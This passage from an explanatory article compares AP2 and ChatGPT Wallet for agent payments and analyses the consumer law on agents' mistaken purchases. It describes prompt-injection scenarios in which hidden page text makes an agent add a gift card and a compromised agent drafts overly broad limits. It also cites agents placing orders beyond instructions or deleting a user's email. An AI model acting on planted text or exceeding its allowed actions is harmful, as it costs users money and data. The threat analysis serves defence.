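| Budget and payment method | Payment Mandate | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |

This division protects the user's privacy. A shop that doesn't see the budget can't know that the user would pay 89.99 and raise its price to match. AP2 also allows a shop to process its own payments, which removes this protection.

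The shop itself checks whether the cart contains the right goods. Suppose the user has allowed one pair of shoes and a budget of 90 euros, and hidden text on the page leads the agent to add a 5-euro gift card to the 84.50-euro cart. An honest shop has to reject this order because the user didn't allow a gift card. But if the shop wrote the hidden text, it has no reason to reject the order. The credential provider sees only a payment of 89.50 euros, which is within the budget, so the payment would probably go through.

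The user would still have good evidence for a refund, since the agent holds both Checkout Mandates and comparing them shows that the gift card was not allowed. For this kind of fraud, AP2 helps more with getting the money back than with stopping the payment.

A shop or credential provider that isn't sure whether an order meets the limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final checkout. An honest shop might do this for a request that doesn't name a specific product, such as "two tickets close to the main stage".

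### Treating the agent as an attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and requires designers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. Most of the defences in Chrome or ChatGPT start from a less strict assumption and try to keep the model from being manipulated, while AP2 tries to limit what a manipulated model can spend. All the checks must run in ordinary code, even when the company performing them also uses a language model.

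| What an attacker or a compromised agent tries | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Using the approval for the shoes to pay for a different cart | The Payment Mandate refers to the original checkout |
| Using an approval after the cart has changed | The shop compares the mandate with its latest checkout |
| Using limits that the user signed for another agent | Only the named agent's key can sign under those limits |
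| Spending more than the budget | The credential provider compares the payment with the limits |
| Placing two orders under one set of limits | The agent's own code must not sign the second, and payment companies may reject it |

The last check is the weakest. An agent isn't supposed to use its limits again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and this rule has to be enforced outside the language model. An attacker who controls the whole agent program may still be able to bypass the rule. The payment companies may then reject the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

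The agent also drafts the mandates, and AP2 does not specify how the agent should determine what the user wants. A compromised agent could propose "any shoes, up to 300 euros" when the user asked for one model under 90 euros. The trusted surface would display these limits accurately, but Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that many people might approve them anyway.

Even when the limits are set correctly, a compromised agent can pick the worst option they allow. AP2 acknowledges this and claims only to bound the damage. An agent can do far more harm with a budget of 5,000 euros for "a family holiday" than with 90 euros for one specific pair of shoes.

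### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has tried two approaches to agent payments. In September 2025, it introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT, built on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it developed with the payment company Stripe. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, each payment token was valid only for specific amounts and merchants. OpenAI later shelved the checkout, and on 13 November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

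ChatGPT Wallet works inside "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and approves the purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes it as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, which the agent can enter in an existing checkout.

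| | AP2 | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop has to do | Sign the checkout and check the mandate | Accept the substitute card number |
| What the user approves | A checkout signed by the shop, or limits set in advance | Each purchase |
| Record of the approval | Signed mandates and receipts, shared among several companies | A record of what the user authorised |
| Purchases while the user is away | Supported since version 0.2 | Planned |

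Wallet's main advantage is that shops can accept it without adopting a new protocol, though some sites may block its purchases unintentionally and fraud systems may decline them. Because purchases go through an ordinary checkout, the user gets no signed statement from the shop of what it agreed to sell. If the wrong shoes arrive, the user can show what they approved but needs the shop's confirmation email to show what the shop accepted.

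OpenAI also warns that approving a payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has received the order, so users should check for the shop's confirmation. An agent that missed the confirmation and tried again would need a new approval, which would give the user a chance to notice the duplicate.

The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product categories and time. Wallet would then depend on limits much as AP2 does, and vague limits would cause the same difficulty.

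### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate shows that a particular key was used to approve a payee, an amount and a set of terms, and that none of these has changed since. It doesn't show that the user read or understood them. AP2 describes the mandates as evidence of what the user "saw", but strictly speaking they show only what the trusted surface was required to display.

A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a budget of $5,000 for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer, made by the airline's agent, that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman recommends that mandates also record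 the user's priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the agent from booking the flights without asking, because software can check whether a fare is refundable, but a condition that rules out every bad hotel is much harder to write.

If an agent takes a user to a fake Walmart shop like the one Guardio built, the user may sign a valid payment to the fraudster for a watch the shop doesn't have. The shop's signature proves only that it offered the watch.

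Payment schemes also protect only the payments that go through them. If the user has saved a card with the shop, finalizeCart can charge that card directly, without a mandate or a token from Wallet. A bank that requires authentication might still catch the charge, but a US card company often has no reason to require it. The earlier stock-checking tool that secretly charges a ten-euro reservation fee also depends on a saved card. These schemes protect users much more if users also delete the cards they have saved with shops.

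Finally, these schemes apply only to payments, where a bank already stands between the user and the shop and has its own reasons to prevent fraud. When OpenClaw moved Yue's email to the trash, there was no such intermediary to check whether she had approved it. An email service could require a signed approval before it deletes messages in bulk, but it would have to build that check itself.

### Is the user bound by the agent's order?

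Suppose an American user asks to see the final cart, the agent calls finalizeCart, and an honest shop charges the saved card and ships the shoes. The shop would first argue that the user has a contract with it.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, partly supports the shop. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The user therefore can't escape the contract just because they never saw the order.

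Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the effect of the error if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. To do so, they must notify the other party promptly, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

The user in this example could send back the unworn shoes, and finalizeCart had no step at which anyone could correct the mistake. It is unsettled whether the user made the error. The user can argue that a program is only a tool, so its mistakes count as the user's own. The shop can hardly object to this view, since it relies on it to hold the user to the contract. But section 10 was written for a person dealing with a machine, such as someone who types 11 instead of 1. A court could decide that it doesn't apply when machines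 act for both sides, and apply the general law on mistakes instead.

The section also gives shops a reason to add a confirmation step. If finalizeCart had opened a page showing the order and waited for approval, the user would have had an opportunity to correct the error, and the shop's position would be much stronger. It is less clear whether the page would count as such an opportunity if only the agent saw it.

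### Whether the payment was unauthorised

Even if there is a contract, the user may be able to dispute the payment. The rules in the US depend on the type of card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It protects consumers from unauthorised transfers, with a major exception. If a consumer gives someone their card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised, even if they go beyond the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's summary, applies the same rule to AI agents and concludes that disputes between users and their banks are largely settled in the bank's favour.

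That seems right for a user who gives an agent their card number. It is less obvious for someone who, like Fowler, only logged an agent in to a shop where they had once saved a card. The regulation also refers to a "person", which an agent is not. If hidden text on a page made the agent place the order, the user could argue that the attacker initiated the payment without any authority. These arguments may well fail, but US courts don't appear to have settled them.

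Regulation Z covers credit cards and treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Mondaq, this is broad enough to include an agent that exceeds its instructions. But consumers can still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The user in the finalizeCart example could refuse the shoes and dispute the charge on that basis. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss.

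Customers can also abuse this route by blaming the agent for a purchase they regret. A shop with too many disputed charges may lose its ability to accept cards. A signed mandate would help the shop by showing that the customer had approved the order or the limits for it.

In the EU, the payer generally doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank skipped strong authentication, unless the payer acted fraudulently. This protects a user whose saved card was charged under an exemption from strong authentication, but only if the payment counts as unauthorised. It is unclear whether a payment started by the user's own agent does.

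### The EU's order-button rule

Article 8(2) of the EU Consumer Rights Directive requires an online shop to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge that they are taking on an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders using a button "or a similar function", its label may contain only "order with obligation to pay" or equally clear words. If the shop doesn't comply, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

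The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in the *Fuhrmann-2* case in 2022. A German hotel's booking page had a button whose label meant "complete booking". The court held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the ordering process, and left the German court to decide whether people would understand those words as an obligation to pay. The name "finalizeCart" is even less clear than "complete booking".

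The rule would strongly favour the user if a tool counts as a "similar function". A shop could then protect itself by giving the tool a name such as "placeOrderWithObligationToPay", so the rule would encourage clear labelling much more than anything in the WebMCP draft does. But lawmakers wrote the rule for people reading buttons, and it is unsettled whether an agent can acknowledge an obligation on the consumer's behalf. If it can, a clear label may bind a user who never saw it; otherwise, many purchases made while the user is away may not be binding on the consumer, even when the user signed precise limits in advance.

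Consumers in the EU can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For the shoes, withdrawing is probably the simplest solution, though the user may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover goods made to order or most hotel bookings and event tickets for specific dates.

### Claims against the agent's provider

If neither the shop nor the bank has to refund the user, the agent's provider might have to. According to Mondaq, this is the real legal risk, because no US statute specifically covers it. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

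Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never said the layover had to be long enough, because people take that for granted. The provider will argue that the booking met the criteria, while the user will argue that the agent should have used common sense. A provider could reduce this risk by asking the user to review the details before each purchase, but this would make the agent less useful.

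OpenAI's terms for Wallet don't resolve the problem. According to Wagman, they leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing rights to dispute card payments. Those rights work best when a shop has failed to deliver what it sold, but in the finalizeCart case the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

Card networks are starting to set their own rules. Mondaq reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Jack Forestell of Visa told The American Bazaar that disputes would still depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said this might change if both did their part but "something happened in the middle". The finalizeCart order is hard to fit into this scheme because the consumer didn't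 intend a purchase but the merchant processed it correctly.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a joint statement by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications. They say that existing consumer law applies and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This makes it difficult for a business to blame its own agent. The statement is less helpful when the problem is a miscommunication between a consumer's agent and a shop's tool, because a different organisation deployed each one.

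Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, also finds no definitive ruling on who is responsible for an agent's mistaken purchases. The likely results for different versions of the finalizeCart order are therefore only estimates:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The description said that the tool charges the card, but the agent misread it | The user, unless they can return the shoes | Whether the agent's provider has to compensate them |
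| The name and description were ambiguous | The shop in the EU, and either side in the US | Whether the order-button rule covers tools, and whether the agent's error counts as the user's |
| The user approved 84.50 and the shop charged 94.50 | The shop, at least for the extra ten | Very little, if the user has a record of the approval |
| Hidden text made the agent place the order | Possibly the user, if they paid by debit card | Whether the payment counts as unauthorised |

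Wagman suggests assigning each kind of loss in advance to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar with chip cards, making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of fraud. Under this principle, the shop would bear losses caused by an ambiguous tool name, because it can fix the name in a minute for every customer. OpenAI would bear the loss for Fowler's eggs, because the grocery service had no way to know that he had asked only for a price.

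Until such rules exist, many disputes will depend on records. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that who bears the loss is often inseparable from who can prove what happened. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that banks may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, which makes it hard for them to find out what happened. In the finalizeCart dispute, the most useful evidence would be the user's original request and the tool's exact name, description and hints when it was called. The shop can change its page the next day, so the client should save a copy.
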